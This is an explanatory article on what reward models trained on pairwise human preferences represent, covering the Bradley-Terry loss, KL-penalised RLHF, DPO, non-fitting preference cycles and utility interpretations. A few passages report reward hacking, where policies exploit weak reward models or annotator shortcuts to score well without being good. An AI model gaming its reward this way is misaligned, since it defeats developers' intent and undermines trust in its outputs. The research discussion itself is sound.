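# What a Reward Model Learned from Pairwise Human Preferences Represents

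## How is a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for the response. Developers use reward models to teach language models qualities that developers can't write down as a rule, such as what makes one explanation clearer or one poem better than another. Human annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train the reward model to score the picked responses higher than the rejected ones, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

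Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked for absolute scores in early experiments, but people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores, even though they carry less information. A comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was, so any information the reward model has about the size of differences must come from somewhere else.

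### One comparison, from prompt to score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response, from Google's Flan-T5-XXL, is just "Jacob Zuma". The other, from OpenAI's GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update and advises checking a recent source, since political positions change. The annotator preferred the second response.

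For training, each comparison becomes a prompt, two texts and a mark on the winner. The annotator may have chosen the winner for its correct name, its caution or its fuller sentence, but the mark is the same in each case. Some interfaces also record how strongly the annotator prefers one text. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But he adds that almost everyone then reduces the labels to chosen and rejected before training.

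The reward model is usually a converted language model. Developers replace the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number. That number is a weighted sum of the features the network computes from the prompt and response (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model).

Suppose the converted network starts out by giving the Zuma response 0.5 and the Ramaphosa response 0.2. Turning two scores into a prediction about the annotator takes a rule, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and which also has a history as a theory of choice:

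$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for their scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a probability. The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. In the example, the Ramaphosa response scores 0.3 lower than the other, so the network predicts a 43% chance that the annotator picks it.

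The annotator did pick it, and the loss measures how badly the prediction missed. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is about 0.85 here. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise the winner's score relative to the loser's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability that the network gave to the wrong outcome, in this case 0.57. If the winner's score had already been 3 higher than the loser's, that probability would have been about 0.05. Because the network uses the same weights to score every response, the adjustment also shifts the scores of other responses, which is how the network learns to score texts that nobody has compared.

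Averaged over the dataset, this is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A statistician would recognise it as logistic regression on differences in score.

### Where the size of a gap comes from

If a pair has only one label, nothing in the loss tells the gap when to stop growing, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. Conflicting labels are what hold it back. Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and 75 choose A. With a gap of $d$ in A's favour, the average loss is

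$$-0.75 \log \sigma(d) - 0.25 \log \sigma(-d).$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d) - 0.75$, which is zero only when the predicted probability is 75%, at a gap of $d = \log(0.75/0.25) = \log 3$, or about 1.1. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.56 at a gap of 1.1, and 0.80 at a gap of 3, where the predicted probability is 95%. This overconfident prediction therefore has a higher loss than not distinguishing the responses at all.

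Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two rewards is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, of the probability $p$ that the first option is preferred to the second. A 90% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2 and a 99% preference to about 4.6. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare reward differences to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

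The same researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. This assumption raises the reward gap implied by a 75% preference from log 3 to log 3.5, about 1.25, so the size of the gap depends on the assumed rule as well as the observed choices.

Real datasets rarely have close to a hundred labels for one pair. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five annotators each to measure agreement. A trained network's estimate of 75% is therefore mostly inferred from many similar pairs, each labeled once.

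### The second stage

Once trained, the reward model can replace the annotators in judging responses. The language model, called the policy in this setting (a probability distribution over responses to a prompt), generates responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable.

Pushed without limit, this goes wrong. In one of their tests Ziegler and colleagues rewarded text for positive sentiment, and they note that optimising such a reward with no constraint would lead to incoherent text. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for straying from the reference model, the language model as it stood before preference training. The policy is then trained to maximise

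$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and it is zero when the two distributions coincide. The weight β sets the price of moving away, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. (Notation varies: Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the weight as 1/β, which reverses the meaning of a large β.)

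Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the responses varied and to keep the policy within the range of texts where the reward model is reliable. In their style experiments, it also helped define the task, because the annotators judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

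where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the best policy takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by the exponential of reward over β, and normalises. With β = 1, a reward gap of log 3 triples the odds of one response against the other relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1 the same gap multiplies those odds by 59,049. An actual training run only approximates this solution.

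The two stages can also alternate. As the policy changes, it produces texts unlike those the annotators originally compared, so developers may collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, annotators preferred the policy trained this way 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's texts. Alternating the stages made no real difference on the simpler style tasks.

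*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) skips the separate reward model. It expresses the reward as a function of the policy, then trains the policy directly on the comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The reward is still implicit in the trained policy.

### Where the method came from and who uses it now

Before the method was applied to text, Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, typically in three to five seconds. Others had already learned rewards from human preferences in smaller settings. Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

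Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. About 5,000 comparisons, each a choice of the best among four continuations, were enough to change its style, and people preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. For summarising, the researchers used 60,000 comparisons. The resulting policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which annotators liked. The researchers suggest that some annotators may have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model learned that shortcut along with the annotators' preferences.

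The best-known early application is InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used around 33,000 prompts for the reward model. People preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The researchers wrote that they had aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

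By 2026, much of the reinforcement learning done on language models uses no preferences. If a program can check a response, by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, it can supply the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time and uses almost no compute, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws the policy can exploit. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so developers still use preference-trained reward models for it. Many developers use both methods. For NVIDIA's latest open models, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), each training sample goes to either a checking program or a reward model, depending on the task. The larger model then also learns from a specialist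 "alignment teacher", which NVIDIA trained mainly by RLHF on data that included newly collected preferences.

Several developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before judging. The version in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) discusses the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the pair. One motive is to reduce reward hacking, where a policy finds text that scores well without being good. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative models generalised better than Bradley-Terry ones and so lowered that risk. But *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that more capable policies increasingly exploit weak reward models, and that substantial failures remain even with generative ones. DeepSeek has moved furthest from the classic design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces all single-number reward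 models with a generative judge that uses written rubrics and needs only a small set of human annotations.

Not all of these scores are Bradley-Terry rewards. NVIDIA trains its generative models to reproduce people's rankings and helpfulness scores, so the difference between two scores need not be a log-odds. The generative model behind *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), however, learned from preference pairs with a loss much like the one above. The classic pipeline is also still in use. For *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers collected 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people, fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to them, and trained a policy against it. A reward model can also be used without training a policy. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), one is used to choose among candidate plans for repairing harm done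 by a software agent. Choosing the top plan depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the KL-penalised objective also depends on the gaps between them.

### What does the number mean?

The training procedure does not determine what the score represents, because the loss depends only on how well gaps in score predict choices. For example, a 75% preference for A over B leads to a gap of log 3 whether one annotator chooses A three times in four or three quarters of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B.

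The score can be read as a utility, a measure of how much a person values the response, which that person's choices reveal with some noise. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, propose instead that the score is the logarithm of a probability distribution over responses that governs an annotator's choices. Under this interpretation, the score already describes the distribution the policy should match. Halpern and colleagues treat the score as the outcome of something like a vote, in which a response does well if people tend to prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Where people compare sequences of actions, as in the robot clips, the score may measure how good each decision was compared with the other options at that moment, rather than a reward. The most cautious reading is that the score is a fitted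 quantity that predicts labels and need not correspond to anything in the annotator's head. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, comes close to this view. It recommends the Bradley-Terry model for its simple loss and explicitly does not claim that human values are literally a single number.

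## What do comparison data determine, and when can one score fit them?

Even with unlimited rows of preference data, developers would learn only how often each combination of prompt, winner and loser occurs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with those frequencies and assume nothing about how annotators choose. Let $P(x,y_1,y_2)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn row has prompt $x$, winner $y_1$ and loser $y_2$. Their conditional preference distribution is then

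$$\omega(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{P(x,y_1,y_2)}{P(x,y_1,y_2) + P(x,y_2,y_1)}.$$

This is the share of comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ that $y_1$ wins. If 100 rows compare A with B and A wins 75 of them, it is 0.75. It is a preference probability for a randomly drawn row, so it combines the annotators' preferences if several people did the labelling. It leaves out how often the two responses were compared, since 75 wins in 100 and 3 wins in 4 give the same value. Developers decide how often each pair is compared, and their decision affects the learned score whenever no score fits the data exactly.

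### The free constant

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 7 to the score of every response to the question about the South African president changes no prediction. The same is true of every other prompt, and each can have a different constant. If a poem scores 5 and an answer to a coding question scores 2, the comparisons are no evidence that the poem is better. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers must either fix a convention, such as an average score of zero, or interpret the scores only through the comparisons they imply. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) therefore aims to learn only the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt.

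The free constant does not change the optimal policy in the second stage of training. It multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which normalization removes. DPO also depends on being able to ignore a constant for each prompt. Writing the reward in terms of the policy leaves a term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which would require a sum over every possible response, but the term is the same for both responses in a comparison and cancels.

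Once developers have chosen the logistic curve, the data do determine the size of the gap between two scores. Doubling every score would change a predicted probability of 75% to 90%.

Comparison data determine the difference between two responses' scores only if a chain of comparisons connects the responses. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare a response from one pair with one from the other. Adding the same constant to the scores of C and D then leaves the fit unchanged. A network will still score all four responses, but it has inferred the gap between A and C from other texts.

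### When one score fits exactly

If scores exist, the score gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each gap is a log-odds, so the log-odds must add along any chain of comparisons. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 2/3. Each comparison then has odds of 2 to 1, or a log-odds of log 2. The log-odds of A over C must be 2 log 2, or log 4, which means odds of 4 to 1 and a probability of 0.8.

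Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the general result that, when no probability is exactly 0 or 1 (which would make the log-odds infinite), an exact score exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. One can construct the score by assigning zero to one response and adding up the log-odds along any path from it to each of the others. All paths to a response give the same score because every loop sums to zero.

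A consistent ranking does not guarantee that a single score can fit the data. If A beats C 70% or 95% of the time, the order is still A, B, C, but no score reproduces all three probabilities. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) make this point in *On the Limitations of Elo* about game ratings, which use the same formula. They argue that many real games are transitive, meaning that a player who beats B also beats everyone B beats, but not additive in the log-odds.

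No single score can exactly fit preferences that form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The log-odds around this cycle sum to 3 log 2, about 2.08, but the differences in any score sum to zero because the cycle ends where it began. Pooling the votes of people who disagree can produce such a cycle even if each person is consistent.

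Many preference datasets cannot be used to detect violations of additivity. If each prompt has only two responses, there are no loops of comparisons to check, and whatever the preference probability is, some score fits it. Testing additivity on one prompt requires at least three responses, with every pair labeled enough times to estimate its preference probability.

### What training returns when no score fits

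The loss has a minimum whether or not the condition holds. Pukdee and colleagues work out what that minimum is by grouping the rows by pair. If the two responses in a row always differ, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + \mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y_1,y_2\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)\Big].$$

The constant $C$ is the loss of a forecaster who knows every preference probability but still can't predict individual labels. The rest of the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted chance of a win, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often annotators compare them. Training therefore projects the preference probabilities onto the Bradley-Terry family by finding the member closest to them under this weighted measure. If a score fits the preference probabilities exactly, minimizing the loss recovers the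 correct probability for every pair that annotators compare. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove the corresponding result for DPO. They study the case where the network is too inflexible to express the right reward.

Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that, if every response has its own freely adjustable score, each response's predicted number of wins at the minimum equals its actual number of wins, counted over all its comparisons. In the cycle, each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one of the other responses and one third with the other. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, each response wins half its comparisons overall. Equal scores reproduce this, so the best-fitting scores are equal and predict 50% for every pair. The loss is 0.693 per comparison, against 0.637 for the perfect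 forecaster. Three responses between which people are truly indifferent would also get equal scores.

Now suppose annotators compare A with B eight times as often as either other pair, with the preference probabilities unchanged. The best-fitting score then puts A first, C second and B last. It predicts that A beats B 64% of the time, close to the true 67%, and that A beats C 57% of the time, though the true figure is 33%. This ranking comes entirely from how often annotators compare each pair. If they had compared B with C most often, B would have come first.

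Not every fitting method has this dependence. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines its score as the least-squares fit to the log-odds, weighting every pair equally. For this cycle, that definition gives three equal scores whatever the schedule.

The projection can also reverse a ranking when there is no cycle of majorities. In one of Xing's examples, A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. A wins a majority against each opponent, but B wins more of its comparisons overall (64% against 60%) because it beats C so often. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the fitted score puts B above A and predicts that A beats B only 47% of the time. Bertrand and colleagues find the same reversal across a range of three-player games in which one player narrowly beats the other two, and one of those two beats the other by a wide margin.

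Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection on synthetic data. They started with preferences that a known score fitted exactly, then added three-way cycles that left each response's total wins unchanged. With 131,072 rows, training came close to the original score on both versions (the typical error was 0.10 without the cycles and 0.07 with them). The predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average without the cycles and by 6.6 with them. More data brings the fitted score closer to its target, but it can't remove the error in the probabilities that comes from the cycles.

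Statisticians have developed formal tests for this, as in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024). Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06.

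In the main analysis, the misfit is real but small. After allowing for noise, the best score loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison, roughly a sixtieth of the loss in the cycle at 2/3. But the test compares whole models, and each probability averages over many prompts and people. This averaging can itself create cycles, and it could also hide larger ones among the responses to a single prompt.

### If winners and losers come from separate sources

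Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of producing data that guarantees an exact fit. Suppose that, for each prompt, the winner comes from one distribution $p_+$ and the loser comes independently from another, $p_-$. The odds that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ are then

$$\frac{p_+(y_1 \mid x)}{p_-(y_1 \mid x)} \;\Big/\; \frac{p_+(y_2 \mid x)}{p_-(y_2 \mid x)},$$

which is one response's density ratio divided by the other's. Taking logarithms gives the reward, up to the usual constant:

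$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

On this reading, the score measures how much more common a response is among winners than among losers. A response that makes up 1% of winners and 0.1% of losers scores log 10. One that makes up 50% of winners and 25% of losers scores only log 2, although it accounts for far more of the wins.

Some datasets come close to meeting the assumption by design. A developer might take every preferred response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model, with no annotator involved. The reward then reflects how the two models differ. The assumption fails badly if someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two texts are closely related.

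The density ratio also fails in ordinary annotation, where a person picks between two given texts. Suppose annotators only ever compare A with B, and A wins 75% of the time. A then makes up 75% of winners and 25% of losers, and B the reverse. The log ratios of winner share to loser share are log 3 for A and −log 3 for B. Their gap is 2 log 3, which would mean that A wins 90% of the time, but the correct gap is log 3. The density ratio gives the wrong reward even though the Bradley-Terry model fits these data perfectly, because the loser in each row is whichever response did not win.

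This is why interpreting the score as a density ratio goes beyond what a good fit establishes. Pukdee and colleagues prove a weak converse: if a score fits exactly, then some pair of independent winner and loser distributions would give the same preference probabilities. Their proof takes almost any distribution for the losers and multiplies it by $e^{r}$ to get the distribution for the winners. Many pairs of distributions therefore lead to the same reward, and none of them need resemble the texts that annotators saw.

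The same ratio appears in noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010. This method estimates a probability density by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. The best classifier's log-odds depend on the log of the ratio of the data density to the noise density. Since the researcher chose the noise, its density is known, and adding its log back gives the log density of the data.

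*Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) studies a version in which the classifier is given some context and must pick the one real item from a set that also contains noise items. With one noise item, the loss is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss, with the real item as winner and the noise item as loser. Even then, the method recovers the true distribution as the data grow. *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) adds that this version needs no normalising constant for each context, for the same reason that a reward model's scores are determined only up to a constant for each prompt.

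In preference data, the losers serve as the noise, but their density is usually unknown. The reward then gives the ratio of the winners' density to the losers' without giving either density. If the losers were spread evenly over all responses, the reward would equal the log density of the winners up to a constant. This resembles the proposal of Dumoulin and colleagues, but their distribution governs an annotator's choices, whereas $p_+$ is the distribution of the winning texts.

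### How margins and connections affect learning

So far the data have been unlimited. With a finite sample, a learned score still puts two responses in the right order as long as its error in the gap is smaller than the true gap, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. They combine this with a bound on the error. With high probability, for any threshold $k > 0$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\text{margin}| \ge k\big) \;-\; \frac{D \cdot \text{complexity}}{k^2\,\lambda}.$$

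Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the score orders correctly, and $D$ is a constant. The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the class of scores and shrinks with more data. The connectivity, $\lambda$, measures how well the training comparisons cover the distinctions that matter in the test. Any two candidate scores give a ratio, which is their average squared disagreement about gaps in the training pairs divided by the variance of their difference on the test responses. The connectivity is the smallest such ratio. If two candidates agree on every training pair but disagree on the test, $\lambda$ is zero and the bound is useless. This happens with A, B, C and D above, where no comparison links the two pairs.

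Their synthetic experiments used 16 items and drew winners and losers independently, so that an exact score always existed. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, made the order easier to learn, especially from small samples. The researchers then varied how they drew the losers. Connectivity was about 3.3 when they drew losers evenly from all items, 0.03 when nearly all the losers were very bad responses, and 0.006 when nearly all were very good ones. Accuracy was poor at both extremes, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing losers to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

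For a test on real data, they trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, using fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four on UltraFeedback, a broad set of instruction-following comparisons.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
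| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, and their comparisons connect poorly to the test. SHP performs better than both despite its smaller margins. UltraFeedback performs best, with larger margins than SHP but less connectivity.

The pattern fits the theory, but four datasets can't establish it, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback also has the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. The margins in the table come from the learned scores, whereas the bound concerns the true scores, which nobody can observe. The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model's ranking.

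## Can the reward be read as a person's utility?

Suppose one annotator labels every pair and some score fits her preference probabilities exactly. If the score is her utility, her choices must vary because her judgment changes from one occasion to the next. Psychologists explained inconsistent choices this way long before reward models existed.

### From wavering judgments to a scale

In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered an observer who compares the same samples of handwriting many times and doesn't always give the same answer. He supposed that each sample makes an impression of quality that fluctuates, and that the observer picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. A sample's scale value is its most common impression. Its dispersion, the standard deviation of the impressions, is large if the sample is hard to judge.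 If the impressions follow normal curves, then

$$S_1 - S_2 = z_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scale values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the dispersions, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two impressions. The quantity $z_{12}$ converts the share of comparisons that the first sample wins into standard deviations, so a 75% share becomes 0.67. The full equation has too many unknowns to solve, because every pair can have its own correlation. In the simplest of Thurstone's five cases, Case V, the impressions are uncorrelated and every sample has the same dispersion. With that dispersion as the unit, the gap is 1.41 times $z_{12}$, or 0.95 for a 75% preference.

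Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it as whatever spacing makes the impressions normally distributed, so he wasn't claiming to have discovered a normal curve in anyone's mind. He thought the definition could still be tested, because a spacing that makes the impressions of one sample normally distributed should do the same for neighbouring samples.

Bradley and Terry took a different route, as Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons*. Bradley was interested in taste tests, which have no natural measuring scale. With only two products, the worth of each is just the probability that a taster picks it. For more products, they gave each one a positive worth $w$ and assumed that the first beats the second with probability $w_1/(w_1+w_2)$. AI developers now call the logarithm of this worth the reward. In one of Bradley's examples, tasters made 372 comparisons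 of four versions of a product. The fitted worths were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14, so the second version should beat the first 83% of the time. It won 80%, and a statistical test gave no reason to doubt the model. The procedure does not measure how much anyone enjoyed the product.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula by assuming that the odds of picking one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. It follows that each option has a positive weight and that people pick options in proportion to their weights. Christiano and colleagues cited this rule when they applied the formula to deep reinforcement learning, and it is also the starting point for reading the reward as a probability distribution.

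Utility enters explicitly in the random utility model, which is standard in economics. The chooser attaches a fixed utility $u$ to each option, adds random noise, and picks the option with the higher total. The shape of the noise determines the link function. Suppose each option's noise independently follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. For the first response to win with a total of $t$, the second response's total must be below $t$. Adding up over all values of $t$, and then substituting $s = e^{-t}$, gives

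$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(t-u_1)}\, e^{-e^{-(t-u_1)}}\; e^{-e^{-(t-u_2)}}\, dt = \int_0^\infty e^{u_1}\, e^{-s(e^{u_1}+e^{u_2})}\, ds = \frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1}+e^{u_2}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with utility in place of reward. If the noise is instead independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the formula becomes $\Phi\big((u_1-u_2)/\sqrt{2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's Case V. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) also derives both formulas, but treats the noise as the bias of a randomly drawn annotator.

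Even if the random utility model is correct, the reward is the utility divided by the scale of the noise. If the Gumbel noise is $b$ times as large, the preference probability becomes $\sigma\big((u_1-u_2)/b\big)$, and the reward that fits it is $u/b$. Two annotators can attach the same utilities to two responses while one has half the noise of the other. If the noisier annotator picks the better response 75% of the time, the less noisy one picks it 90% of the time, and a reward model trained on the less noisy annotator's labels learns a gap twice as wide. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone looked back on his own scale and described its unit as "frankly subjective".

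A different mental process can also produce the logistic formula. In the drift-diffusion model, which *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes as the dominant model of choice and response time in psychology and neuroscience, a person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries. If the evidence drifts towards one response at rate $v$, the boundaries lie at a distance $a$ on either side of the starting point, and the noise has unit size, then the log-odds of choosing that response are $2av$. The reward gap therefore combines how strongly the evidence favours a response with how much evidence the annotator requires before answering. If an annotator who chooses the favoured response 75% of the time doubles the evidence she requires, she will choose it 90% of the time and take 3.2 times as long on average, although she values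 the responses the same as before. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several more derivations, including one that singles out the model as the simplest under certain constraints. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation of the annotator's choices.

### What "utility" can mean here

An ordinal utility only ranks responses. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 express the same preferences as 1, 2 and 100.

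The gaps between von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are also meaningful, because they come from choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between getting response B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, then B's utility is halfway between those of A and C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) behaves as if she were maximising the average of such a utility. Lambert says RLHF relies on this theorem to justify fitting a single number. He objects that annotators satisfy essentially none of its conditions, because their preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, have many dimensions and can be circular when the choices are complex.

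A more basic obstacle is that annotators don't choose between gambles. Even if an annotator were perfectly rational, we couldn't tell from her labels whether she'd accept a 10% risk of a terrible answer for a 90% chance of an excellent one.

The difference in reward between two responses reflects how consistently the annotator picks one over the other, measured in units of her choice noise. If the assumptions about noise hold, a reward model trained on ordinary labels could estimate this scale, or just the ranking. The scale would match her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility only if her noise, measured in units of that utility, were the same for every pair. Some evidence suggests that the two are at least related. In 1951 Mosteller and Nogee estimated people's utilities for money from bets that they accepted about half the time. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) recounts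 that in the remaining decisions, people picked the option with the higher estimated utility more often when the difference in utility was larger. This supports the idea that consistency rises with the difference in utility, but it doesn't establish the shape of the curve.

Reinforcement learning treats the reward as a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, because it maximises the average reward over responses sampled from the policy. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with this using an AI system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. The right choice depends on how much better the good outcome is, which a ranking of the outcomes doesn't show.

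### Does a more consistent choice mean a bigger difference?

The assumed curve alone can change the relative size of two gaps. In the table, the unit is the gap for a 75% preference.

| Preference probability | Gap with logistic link | Gap with normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 4.58 |

The choice of curve hardly matters for moderate preferences, and Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice. It matters a good deal for strong preferences. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the predicted probability that a person prefers one option can't exceed 95%, however large the gap in reward.

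Data could in principle show which curve is right, but it would take many labels. Suppose five responses form a chain in which each one beats the next 75% of the time. The logistic model then predicts that the first loses to the last once in 82 comparisons, and the normal model predicts once in about 287. Telling these predictions apart requires hundreds of labels for a single pair, and most preference datasets have only one label per pair.

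Both curves also assume that the noise is equally large for every pair. Thurstone questioned this in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) with an example of three handwriting samples, A, B and C, each better than the last but harder to judge. The standard deviation of the judgments is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. Thurstone placed B one of A's standard deviations above A, and C one of B's standard deviations above B. The second gap is then 1.5 times the first, yet judges notice both differences equally often, 71% of the time.

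Checking the model's fit would probably not reveal this error. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the two 71% preferences makes the gaps equal and predicts that C beats A about 86% of the time, close to the true figure of 84.5% on Thurstone's assumptions. The scores predict choices accurately even though they get the relative size of the gaps wrong by half.

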